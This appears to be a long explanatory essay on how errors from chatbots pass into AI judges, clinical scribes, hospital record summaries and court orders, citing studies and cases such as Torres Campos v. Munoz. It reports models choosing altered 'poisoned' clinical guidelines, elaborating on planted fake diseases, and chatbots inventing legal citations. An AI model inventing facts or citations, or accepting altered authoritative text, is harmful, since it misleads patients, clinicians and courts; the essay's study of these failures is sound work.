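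In one version of the product test, GPT-4 chose the product with GPT-4's description 88% of the time, and GPT-3.5 chose it 89% of the time. Research assistants, who didn't know which description was which, chose it only 28% of the time. Most of the models also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, but the assistants chose those 60% of the time, so the model-written abstracts may simply have been better.

This might seem to be a preference for a model's own style, in which case moving text to a tool from another company would avoid it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested that idea on data from the published version of the experiment, in which five models each wrote descriptions and each chose between them and the human ones. The calculation is a subtraction:

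own-model premium = how often models chose their own text over a person's − how often they chose another model's text over a person's

For products, the premium was 1.3 percentage points (78.8% − 77.5%). Across products, paper abstracts and film summaries, it was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may well be zero. The shared preference was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, so moving text from one company's chatbot to another company's tool probably doesn't avoid the effect. Żatuchin runs a business that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest, but the calculation uses public data that anyone can check.

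Familiarity is one possible cause. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The same review includes studies in which models favoured text from related models by 3 to 12 points, so a shared developer may still matter in some tasks.

A model that prefers a well-written description won't necessarily believe a false statement. Another experiment that Żatuchin reviewed found that models favoured their own text when the prompt was about style, but not when it was about facts. This preference may therefore affect a tool that picks the better of two advertisements but not one that checks a notice period. The five models in Żatuchin's analysis date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

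A cleaner experiment would keep the facts and change only the style, but this is hard when a model does the rewriting. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini to rewrite consumer complaints in plain, formal and simple English, with instructions to preserve every claim, "including its strength and certainty". Belem and colleagues found that such instructions reduce changes in certainty but leave many in place. A test of formal style may therefore partly measure the effect of confident wording.

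*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) put medical questions to models in plain and in technical language, and varied how the patient framed the question. Technical language did not clearly change how much the framing affected any model's answers. This is some evidence that technical wording doesn't generally sway models more, but the study tested the wording of questions, while a summary carried from one model to another presents its contents as facts.

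### Choosing between a real guideline and an altered one

Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, tested false signs of authority more directly. They gave 21 models 500 hospital cases, each with an authentic excerpt from a clinical guideline and a copy with a single alteration. The models had to choose the more trustworthy version, and they picked the altered one in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. Random guessing would pick it half the time.

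| Alteration | Models chose the altered version |
|---|---|
| Drug safety warning removed | 61.7% |
| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| False endorsement added | 47.4% |
| Made-up journal citation added | 39.3% |
| Version marked as out of date | 11.9% |

The study tested ten kinds of alteration, including the five in the table. Its counts for all ten add up to 12,002 decisions instead of 10,500, so the rate for each alteration is only approximate. Even so, adding a sign of authority didn't seem to persuade the models. They chose the version with a false endorsement slightly less than half the time, and the one with a made-up citation even less often. They did worst when the alteration removed a warning, which leaves nothing odd in the text.

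Some of the made-up citations were crude, with identifiers such as "10.9999/fake", and GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 92.5% of the cases with a made-up citation. More convincing fakes, like those that have misled courts, would be a harder test. A few models counted the citations in the altered version's favour, describing them as "additional evidence". Much more often, the models missed the difference, and in 67.2% of the wrong choices the model described the two versions as equivalent or used similar wording.

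Order affected the models' choices more than content did, and they picked whichever version came first 72.7% of the time. A model that picked the first version at that rate without reading either would be right 27.3% of the time when the altered version came first and 72.7% when it came second. The actual figures were 36.7% and 82.3%, so the content improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points in each case. A receiving system that puts a pasted summary above the official record could in principle favour the summary because of its position alone.

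The three models that reason at length before answering chose correctly 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% for the rest. The best of them, DeepSeek Reasoner, reached 78.2%, but fell below 50% when the alteration was a missing warning or a wrong dose.

### Invented diseases and a one-line warning

In an earlier study, published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, Omar and others at Mount Sinai planted a made-up disease, symptom or test in each of 300 fictional cases. These included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay. The six chatbots in the study accepted or elaborated on such details in 50% to 82% of cases. For example, one chatbot described the non-existent Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food. Deleting the disease's name from that answer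 would leave the false description in place.

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, question how much experiments like this reveal about medical practice. They reviewed 33 tests of medical models and judged that only 11 resembled something a clinician might plausibly ask. They classed the planted-detail study as unrealistic, saying it involved intentional misrepresentation.

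That objection is only partly fair, because researchers trying to fool a model aren't the only source of invented diseases. Chatbots invent medical details without being asked to, and a patient can carry one into a clinic in good faith. The receiving model would then get much the same input as in the experiment, though nobody meant to deceive it. The objection does apply to the rates. Every case in the study contained an invention, and nobody knows what share of the summaries that people carry between models do, so the 50% to 82% can't be used to estimate how often a clinic's system would go wrong.

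The researchers also ran the cases with a one-line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, Klang describes the warning as "cutting those errors nearly in half". Respan, an AI company, gives the study's average error rates as 65.9% without the warning and 44.2% with it, a reduction of about one-third.

The warning worked far better on a newer model. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on a planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single cautionary prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. So GPT-5 could avoid most of these errors, but usually didn't unless the prompt gave it a reason for doubt. The AI reviewer's behavior also depended on what it believed about the text, since it checked fewer facts after its prompt understated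 the error rate.

Reminders also helped with a different failure, obeying unsafe instructions. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that in a test of 20 models with publicly available parameters, brief reminders to verify or escalate a risky request reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. The models in that test had to resist an unsafe instruction, which doesn't require noticing a false fact.

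GPT-5 appears to be the only newer model on which anyone has repeated the planted-detail test, and later models have since replaced it. The discharge-note study used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so its 46.1% is probably too high for the best models now in use. That is only a guess, because GPT-5 did worse than the older model on the planted-detail test until it got a warning. Small models may also stay in use for a long time, for instance in hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers.

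A developer can easily add a warning to a receiving system without knowing which texts came from a chatbot. But a warning that made a model treat everything as doubtful would also lower the error rate. Before relying on a warning, a hospital would need to test it on accurate notes too, including notes about rare diseases whose names sound invented, and count how often the model rejects true statements.

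## A patient's chatbot summary in a clinic that uses AI

In the discharge-note experiments, researchers put a false claim directly into a model's input. A chatbot's mistake takes a longer route in a clinic. The patient describes her symptoms to the chatbot and takes its summary to an appointment. An AI scribe, which listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note, may include in the draft whatever she reads out. The doctor signs the note, and months later another model may summarize the record that contains it. Researchers have measured several parts of this route, but apparently nobody has followed a single error through all of it.

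In an invented case, a woman who takes ramipril, a blood pressure drug that can cause a dry cough, has been coughing for three weeks. She asks a chatbot about the cough but doesn't think to mention the ramipril. The chatbot replies that the cough "could possibly be asthma" and writes half a page for her to show her doctor. The suggestion is reasonable given what she typed, but it is probably wrong.

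### How common each step is

CBS News reports in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice each week, and that in July 2026 OpenAI added a section where they can share their medical records. Sim writes in *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (2026) that people use chatbots to research symptoms, understand test results and prepare for appointments.

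There is less evidence on how often the answers reach a doctor. Tebra, which sells software to medical practices, surveyed 211 US healthcare providers in February 2026, and 38% reported that patients regularly bring ChatGPT summaries to appointments, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT is showing up in patient appointments, healthcare providers report*. The survey is small and was run by a vendor. It also counts providers, so it doesn't show what share of patients bring a summary, and "regularly" could mean several times a day or once a month.

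In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals were using generative AI in clinical work and another 24.7% planned to start soon, according to figures cited in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). The share using it is probably higher now. But the 31.5% covers generative AI of every kind, and multiplying it by Tebra's 38% wouldn't show how often a chatbot's summary reaches a clinic's AI, because Tebra's figure counts providers rather than hospitals.

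The summary can enter the clinic's systems in two main ways. A scribe that only listens doesn't receive a printout on the doctor's desk, but if the patient reads the summary aloud, the scribe receives it as part of her speech. Unless she mentions the chatbot, nothing separates its words from hers. If she pastes the summary into a message on the clinic's patient portal, a tool that drafts replies can receive it word for word.

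### What gets lost before the appointment

The woman's omission is common. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to act as though they had the problem at home. Participants named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

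When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they named one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The participants then named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. Some of the loss therefore occurred while people described the problem, and a larger share occurred when they decided what to take from the answer. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than those who used one. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

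Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added more later. The models also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

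People were also poor at filtering what the models suggested. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they dropped correct suggestions almost as readily as wrong ones. Some users did better. One steered the chatbot away from its mistakes, and another held back a fact and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

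The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real cough knows more about it than a written scenario includes. They also wrote a list of conditions for the researchers, whereas a patient who prints the chatbot's whole summary passes on everything in it. All three models are now old. A newer chatbot might ask what medication the woman takes, or find ramipril in the records she has uploaded, which would remove the error before it reached anyone.

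Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model playing each patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results on the same scenarios. Experiments that use software instead of a person to carry the text, including most experiments on chains of models, could therefore underestimate how much is lost when a person carries it.

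### From speech to a signed note

At the appointment, the woman reads out "could possibly be asthma". Her doctor asks about medication, learns that she takes ramipril and says, "I think that's the cause, so we'll switch you to something else. If you're still coughing in a month, we'll do a breathing test for asthma." An accurate note would record that the patient raised asthma after using a chatbot, that the doctor suspects the ramipril, and that the breathing test will be done only if she is still coughing in a month. The scribe could instead list "possible asthma" as the doctor's assessment, or record the test as ordered.

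Scribes do make errors of this kind. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the resulting 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were US clinic visits and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote. Two scribes received audio and the third received a transcript. None had access to a patient record.

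The researchers found at least one verified error in 177 of the notes, or 31.3%. Several types of error could affect a chatbot's suggestion, including some that changed the source of a statement. A temperature that a patient had taken at home appeared among the clinic's own measurements as an impossible 13.7°C. In ten telephone consultations, two of the scribes recorded the patient's own reports as physical examination findings. When a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, one note recorded that explanation as part of the current consultation.

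Other errors recorded a plan or a possibility as a fact. Scribes listed an ECG as done when the patient still had to book it, and recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. All three scribes made errors like these. In 22 consultations, one scribe also left out diagnoses that clinicians had stated aloud. If that scribe left out the remark about ramipril, asthma would be the only explanation in the woman's note.

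### Why the count depends on the reviewer

The 31.3% depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judged each error. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 search every note twelve times. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared these 5,898 with the transcript. Both were told to reject any error they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618. Many of these were the same mistake found by different searches, and the researchers estimate that about 265 were distinct.

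They then took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again under a lenient instruction. It now had to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
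| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The first and last rows use the same model, notes and transcripts, so the difference between 9.3% and 79.0% comes from the instruction alone. The choice of model also matters, since GPT-5.5 alone found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude did under the same strict instruction. A hospital can't compare two companies' error rates unless it knows how each company counted errors.

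Doctors seem to be closer to the lenient standard. Two clinicians reviewed separate samples without knowing which errors the panel had upheld. One judged 20 of 21 upheld errors to be real and the other all 12, but they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be real. This suggests that the panel was too strict, although Fox and colleagues point out that clinicians may tend to accept an error once someone has flagged it.

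The strict standard probably undercounts hardening in particular. The panel upheld 32.2% of possible errors in doses and measurements, which a reviewer can check against a number in the transcript. It upheld only 4.5% of those in which a scribe had written a plan as done or a possibility as definite, the lowest rate of any type. Deciding whether "possible asthma" overstates what the doctor said takes more judgment than checking a dose.

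The lack of a patient record probably raised the error count. The scribes invented names, sexes and calendar dates that a hospital's own system might have supplied, and without those errors the rate falls to 24.8%. The audit also had no doctors' notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a company that makes scribes, which found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Some of these errors would therefore probably occur without AI.

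A second model can't easily replace the doctor's check. Fox and colleagues describe companion research in which models were good at spotting content that a note had added or altered, but scored only 0.50 to 0.63 at spotting missing content, where 0.5 is chance. If a scribe records the asthma suggestion but leaves out that it came from a chatbot, an automatic check may well miss the omission.

### Ontario's tests and the doctor's signature

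Ontario's government approved AI scribes despite errors like these. The province's Auditor General reviewed tests in which 20 approved scribes had each processed two simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. All 20 had accuracy problems, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026) reports that nine of them made up information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed. Some scribes also recorded prescriptions wrongly or left out details about mental health, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*.

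Two conversations are too few to estimate how often a scribe makes mistakes. The consultant Will Falk also objected that the evaluation took place several years ago and that better systems have since appeared (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). Both points limit what the tests show about current products. Even so, the approval process should not have let through systems whose notes contained invented treatments.

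*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) recommends that AI scribes require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, agreed, but committed only to working with vendors to find out whether future contracts could include this requirement. It refused to give accuracy and security more weight when choosing AI systems, though it accepted minimum scores. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as purchasing is disciplined and people review the notes.

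The woman's doctor can compare the note with her own memory of the visit, whereas the caseworker in the tenant's case had no lease to look at. That advantage fades quickly, though, and a doctor who signs twenty notes at the end of the day may not remember who first mentioned asthma. A confirmation box would show that the doctor clicked it, but not how carefully she read the note. Neither Fox and colleagues nor the Ontario tests measured how many errors doctors catch before signing.

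Fox and colleagues suggest looking first at allergies and medication, examinations that may never have happened, the patient's name and sex, the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud, and plans recorded as already carried out. Patients can also prompt a check. Shelley Spence, the Auditor General, told her doctor that her voice didn't sound as it normally does and asked the doctor to look at the scribe's transcript afterwards.

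### When the summary arrives as a message

If the woman doesn't need an appointment, she might paste the chatbot's half-page summary into a portal message and ask for an inhaler. In some clinics, a model drafts a reply, which a clinician can edit and send or ignore. That model then receives the chatbot's exact words before a doctor has asked her about medication.

Clinicians ignored most of the drafts in early trials. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including several in working clinics. English and colleagues found that staff used 12% of drafts, and Garcia and colleagues reported an average of 20%. In Afshar and colleagues' trial the figure was 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a later follow-up, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through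 patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of drafted replies. Its authors likewise found that clinicians used few drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them.

A clinician will therefore probably read a draft that repeats a chatbot's error before it reaches the patient, but can shorten it or make it less effusive without questioning whether the patient has asthma. In a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, Chen and colleagues found that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Doctors' replies were also more consistent when they worked from drafts, so a draft may influence what they send even when they edit it.

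Most of these studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so their error rates are out of date. They mainly rated the drafts for accuracy, tone and usefulness, and didn't plant a chatbot's mistake in a patient's message to see whether the reply repeated it. The other information the tool receives could greatly affect its reply. English and colleagues found that some replies became useful once the prompt included the doctor's latest assessment and plan. A tool might connect the cough to the ramipril if it had the woman's medication list, but would be unlikely to do so from her message alone.

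The drafts did help staff in other ways. In Garcia and colleagues' trial, clinicians' workload and exhaustion scores fell significantly, although the clinicians did not spend less time on messages.

### When another model summarizes the record

Suppose the doctor signed a note containing "possible asthma". Eight months later, the woman goes into hospital with a racing heartbeat, and a model summarizes her records for the doctors there. If they read that she may have asthma, they might avoid beta-blockers, which slow the heart but can make asthma worse. By then the cough has stopped, and nobody at the hospital knows that a chatbot suggested asthma.

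*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested this part of the route. The researchers gave models the notes written before discharge for 300 hospital admissions and had them write the part of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. They then compared the results with the doctors' original versions. The records came from MIMIC-III, a US database that predates language models.

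For the main test, they chose a diagnosis that didn't appear in the record. Qwen3.8-27B, the model that prepared the records, first reworded a passage from one of the notes without changing its meaning. It then added the diagnosis to a copy of the reworded passage as an unconfirmed possibility. A second model summarized both versions of the record. Since both contained the same AI rewording, any difference should come from the added diagnosis or from chance variation between runs. The researchers counted a diagnosis as carried only if it appeared in one summary and not the other:

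carried rate = pairs where only the altered record's summary mentions the diagnosis ÷ all pairs

Gemma-4-26B, the main model that read the records, carried over 24.6% of diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Across the five other models tested, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second.

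The two models whose summaries of the original records scored highest for accuracy carried over the most planted diagnoses, and the one that scored lowest carried over the fewest. This may be because a thorough summary keeps more of everything, including things that shouldn't be in the record. The length of the addition may also matter. When another model, Nemotron, wrote shorter additions of about five or six words instead of 16, Gemma carried over only 10.2% and 8.3%. When the additions were of similar length, the rates were about the same whichever model wrote them. If this holds up in larger samples, a chatbot's paragraph explaining why the cough might be asthma would be more likely to be carried over than the words "possible asthma".

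Even Gemma left out about three-quarters of the related diagnoses. Leaving out a diagnosis helps the reader of that summary, but the diagnosis stays in the record, where the next model may pick it up.

### Why the quality scores didn't change

At most 0.6% of pairs had a summary that presented a planted diagnosis as confirmed. This is better than the experiments on paraphrasing would suggest, but the prompt told the models to hedge any finding in the same way as the notes did. The scoring also had only three categories (confirmed, possible and absent), so a change from "cannot be excluded" to "suspected" would still have counted as "possible".

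Standard quality scores didn't reveal the errors. Liu and colleagues made 70 comparisons between summaries of the altered and unaltered records, using measures of wording and ratings by another model. Only two showed a statistically significant difference, and both differences were tiny. With 95% intervals, chance alone would produce about three or four. Like the averages in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, these scores can hide a single error, so a hospital that monitors only average quality could miss the woman's asthma.

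Some of the planted diagnoses weren't errors, though. Gurgenci, a clinician and one of the researchers, reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were errors. Most of the others were reasonable given the patient's record. This was partly because the researchers had used billing codes to decide which diagnoses were absent, and the notes sometimes described the same condition in other words. Gurgenci found that ten diagnoses had carried over, and seven of those were errors. The share of summaries that picked up an error was therefore probably lower than 24.6%.

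Gurgenci judged that five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had deliberately filled half the sample with cases where the automatic evaluator had found a carried diagnosis, so seven out of 14 doesn't mean that half of all genuine errors carry over.

Liu and colleagues also describe how such an error can start with an accurate remark. When a patient keeps asking whether a cancer has returned, the doctor may write that this is unlikely only to address the question, and a model may then treat the cancer's return as a real possibility. Patients who arrive with a chatbot's list of conditions could make this more common, because the scribe may write down each condition that the doctor rules out aloud.

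### AI wording and AI content

In a second test, Liu and colleagues added whole notes to the same records. Some were AI summaries of the earlier notes, and others were passages copied from those notes or standard filler text. When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, all seven models tested wrote slightly worse discharge summaries than with the same amount of copied text. Their scores on ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely the wording follows the doctor's version, fell by 0.66 to 1.13 points out of 100. For Gemma, the drop in quality was about half the normal variation between two runs on the same record.

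To find out whether AI wording was to blame, the researchers had Qwen reword the copied passages while keeping their content. Rewording them changed Gemma's ROUGE-L score by 0.07 points or less, whether the passages made up 10%, 25% or half of the record. At those shares, AI summaries lowered the score by 0.28, 0.59 and 0.92 points compared with the reworded passages. The harm came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style. With them in the record, Gemma wrote longer discharge summaries with more claims that weren't in the doctor's version. Many of those claims may have been true, since the share that contradicted the doctor's version barely changed.

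Using a different model for each job wouldn't have helped. When Qwen read records containing its own summaries, its score fell about as much as Gemma's. The result also suggests that rewriting AI text in a more human style wouldn't by itself make a clinic's records safer, although clinical style may still affect whether a model treats a claim as true. Liu and colleagues measured how well models summarized the text and didn't ask them to judge whether it was true.

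All the additions were artificial, and none came from a patient's chatbot. Liu and colleagues used models they could run on their own computers, so the leading commercial models may do better or worse. In a real hospital, one model's summary can become part of what the next model reads, but the experiment covers only a single reading of each record and doesn't test how errors build up over several rounds.

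Hospitals face a separate problem if developers use such records to train new models. He et al. repeatedly trained models only on text from the previous round, and rare but serious findings, such as a collapsed lung, disappeared from the models' reports. Mixing in real data and filtering for quality largely preserved the variety in the reports. Training on AI text changes the model itself, whereas the woman's possible asthma could reach a hospital summary without any training.

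### Asking to see the whole chat

Doctors don't generally want patients to stop using chatbots. In Tebra's survey, 60% of providers said generative AI helped explain medical terms, 52% valued ChatGPT for preparing questions before a visit, and 29% believed it improved patients' engagement. But 64% thought patients' use of ChatGPT increased the risk of misinformation, 44% thought it added confusion to appointments, and 37% reported that patients had made serious health decisions based on its output before consulting anyone.

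Jordan Dale, a doctor who also leads health AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, asks patients to take him through their whole chatbot conversation instead of just showing him the result. He has found that some patients who got a different diagnosis from a chatbot had forgotten to give it their full list of medications, while others hadn't mentioned whether their pain went away when they moved in a certain way. He says the chatbot often gets only "a snippet of your situation because that was easy to type in" (Benton, 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*).

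In the woman's case, the chat would show the doctor what the summary alone doesn't, that she had never mentioned ramipril to the chatbot and that it had written "could possibly be", a hedge she might have dropped when she read the summary out. Bean and colleagues found missing information in more than half of the chats they read closely, which gives this practice some indirect support.

Nobody appears to have tested whether doctors who see the chat catch more errors, and Dale's account is one doctor's experience. Seeing the chat helps the doctor more than it helps the next model, because unless she says aloud or types in the note that the information came from a chatbot, the scribe has only the patient's words and a later model has only the note.

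Consumer tools such as ChatGPT Health fall outside HIPAA, the US law that protects medical privacy, and Dale says this makes doctors reluctant to use them with a patient's records during an appointment. Reading the chat on the patient's phone avoids that problem but takes time. A doctor with only a minute could start with the patient's first message, which is usually short and is where people in Bean and colleagues' experiment often left something out.

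## Invented court cases that moved from filings into court orders

A lawyer can check a case citation by looking it up. "Marriage of Twigg (1984) 34 Cal.3d 926" refers to page 926 of volume 34 in a series that prints decisions of the California Supreme Court. The case on that page is a criminal one, *People v. Mozingo*. *Marriage of Twigg* doesn't exist, yet a California family court relied on it in a signed order about a dog. Nobody told a court that it was fake until at least eleven months after the hearing.

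### From a Reddit article to a signed order

Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership in 2022. Two years later, Torres asked a court in San Diego for shared custody of Kyra, a dog that lived with Munoz. Munoz's cousin Roxanne Chung Bonar, a lawyer, represented her for free. The California Court of Appeal traced the route of a fake citation in the case in *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, decided in March 2026. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the opinion in full.

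*Twigg* came from a Reddit article about pet custody by the blogger Sassafras Patterdale, who described the case as a "watershed" ruling that custody decisions must consider the parties' emotional well-being. A paralegal friend sent the article to Munoz, who shared it with Bonar at a family dinner. Munoz later said she hadn't realized the case was fictitious, and Bonar said she had "genuinely believed it". The opinion doesn't record whether the friend had checked it.

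Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer refusing shared custody, and cited *Twigg* and a second case, *Marriage of Teegarden* (1995). The real *Teegarden* dates from 1986, has a different citation and concerns financial support for a husband with lupus. Munoz also cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the court. Torres's lawyer filed a reply that disputed parts of the declaration but didn't mention that *Twigg* was fake.

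After a hearing in September 2024, the court commissioner acting as judge ruled against Torres and told Torres's lawyer to write up the ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* explains that courts commonly have one side draft the order. The draft cited both fake cases. The court approved it as matching what the commissioner had said at the hearing. That is a sensible check on a draft order, but it doesn't show whether the cited cases exist.

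Nobody knows how *Teegarden* got into the draft. Munoz's declaration cited only *Twigg*, so Torres's lawyer may have taken *Teegarden* from Bonar's letter or from something said at the hearing, which has no transcript. Every reader the opinion mentions up to this point was a person.

Torres appealed, and Bonar cited both cases again. Bonar later told the Court of Appeal that she had "mistakenly assumed" somebody had vetted the citations, because they were in the lower court's official record. But she and her client had introduced *Twigg* themselves before it appeared in the order.

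Torres's lawyer finally told the court that the cases were invented. Bonar called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and said her opponent had failed to do basic legal research. She also supplied a decision date for *Twigg* and two more citations, all of them false. The court then ordered her to send a copy of *Twigg* from an official reporter, and she admitted that the case didn't exist.

### Where AI came in

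The Court of Appeal did not establish who or what invented *Twigg*. The blogger may have got it from a chatbot, but nobody has shown that. According to the court, AI had apparently generated the false *Teegarden* citation. At oral argument, Bonar said she had no paid subscription to a legal research service at the time and had been using other online resources, including AI. She conceded AI tools may have given her false information about both cases.

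The extra details about *Twigg* weren't in the article, the declaration or the order, and Bonar said she couldn't remember where she had found them. She may have typed the citation into a chatbot and asked about the case. If so, the chatbot was a receiving system that added to the error by inventing a date and two more citations for the nonexistent case. One of the chatbots in the Mount Sinai experiment did much the same when it described the symptoms of Helkand Disease. This is a guess, but it would be the only handover in the case where a model received the text.

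Mixon (2026), in *Citation Laundering*, also suggests that Bonar went back to the source of the original problem to defend it. The court's findings support this more clearly for *Teegarden* than for *Twigg*, whose origin is still unknown. Mixon, a managing attorney at another division of the California Court of Appeal, wrote in a personal capacity.

A lawyer can pick up an invented case from an internet search without opening a chatbot. In November 2026, the *Guardian* reported that an English crown prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court, and the reference was understood to have come from an AI answer that appeared during a search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

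### Why one order stood and others fell

The Court of Appeal said the family court had clearly abused its discretion by relying on fake cases. It let the order stand because a party who could have objected to an error in the trial court but didn't usually loses the right to raise it on appeal. Torres's own lawyer had written the fake cases into the order and submitted it without checking them. The court could have overlooked this, but said that would excuse the lawyer's failure.

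Torres also wanted the appeal judges to adopt a new test for deciding who gets a pet. They declined to consider it because Torres hadn't provided a record of the hearing. They fined Bonar $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar. They also pointed out that the family court might have reached the same result using real law.

In an earlier Georgia case, *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial court relied on two fictitious cases in an order refusing a wife's request to reopen her divorce. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both cases in an earlier filing and appears to have drafted the order. When the wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal, Lynch didn't address this, and 11 of the 15 citations in her brief were bogus. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated (cancelled) the order and sent the case back for a new hearing. It also imposed a $2,500 penalty, the most it could.

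The judges suspected AI but made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the fake cases into the order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* says this was the first time its author had seen a court point out that a judge had included such a citation.

### Fake citations in a murder case

The role of AI is clearer in *Payne v. State*, because the lawyer admitted using it. Hannah Payne asked for a new trial after a court sentenced her to life in prison plus 13 years for murder, false imprisonment and a firearms offence. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, Georgia, used AI software to draft the briefs opposing her request and the proposed order refusing it. She didn't check the citations. The trial judge issued the order in September 2025.

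In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, Justice Land (2026) set out the errors for the Georgia Supreme Court. The justices had identified nine bad citations in the order, to cases that either didn't exist or didn't support the point. Leslie then identified 12 more in her trial court briefs, one of which was also in the order. The justices found another that she had missed, in both the briefs and the order. The order therefore contained at least 11 bad citations, and the briefs behind it at least 22. Leslie also withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

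When the justices first asked about the order, at oral argument in March 2026, Leslie said she didn't believe the citations had been in the version she submitted, and said someone had revised it. Nine days later, she acknowledged in an affidavit that she had used AI to draft the proposed order as well as the briefs.

The court suspended her from practising before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of legal training. It admonished her and the district attorney's office, although two justices disagreed with admonishing the office. It also vacated the order. This didn't overturn Payne's conviction, but the trial judge must rule again on Payne's request for a new trial, and neither side's lawyers may draft the new order.

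In *Payne*, Leslie and the trial judge let the citations through, and the justices and presumably their staff caught them. Nothing in the opinion suggests that a model read the filings at any stage.

| Case | Who drafted the order | Who first cited the fake cases | Result for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* | Apparently the winning side | The winning side | Vacated |
| *Torres Campos* | The losing side | The winning side | Upheld |
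| *Payne* | The winning side | The winning side | Vacated |

The orders in *Shahid* and *Payne* were set aside when the side that had drafted them was defending them, whereas in *Torres Campos* the side that had drafted the order was attacking it. The difference in outcome had nothing to do with how badly the fake cases had affected the reasoning. That problem was arguably worst in *Torres Campos*, where the family court cited no real case for its view of the law.

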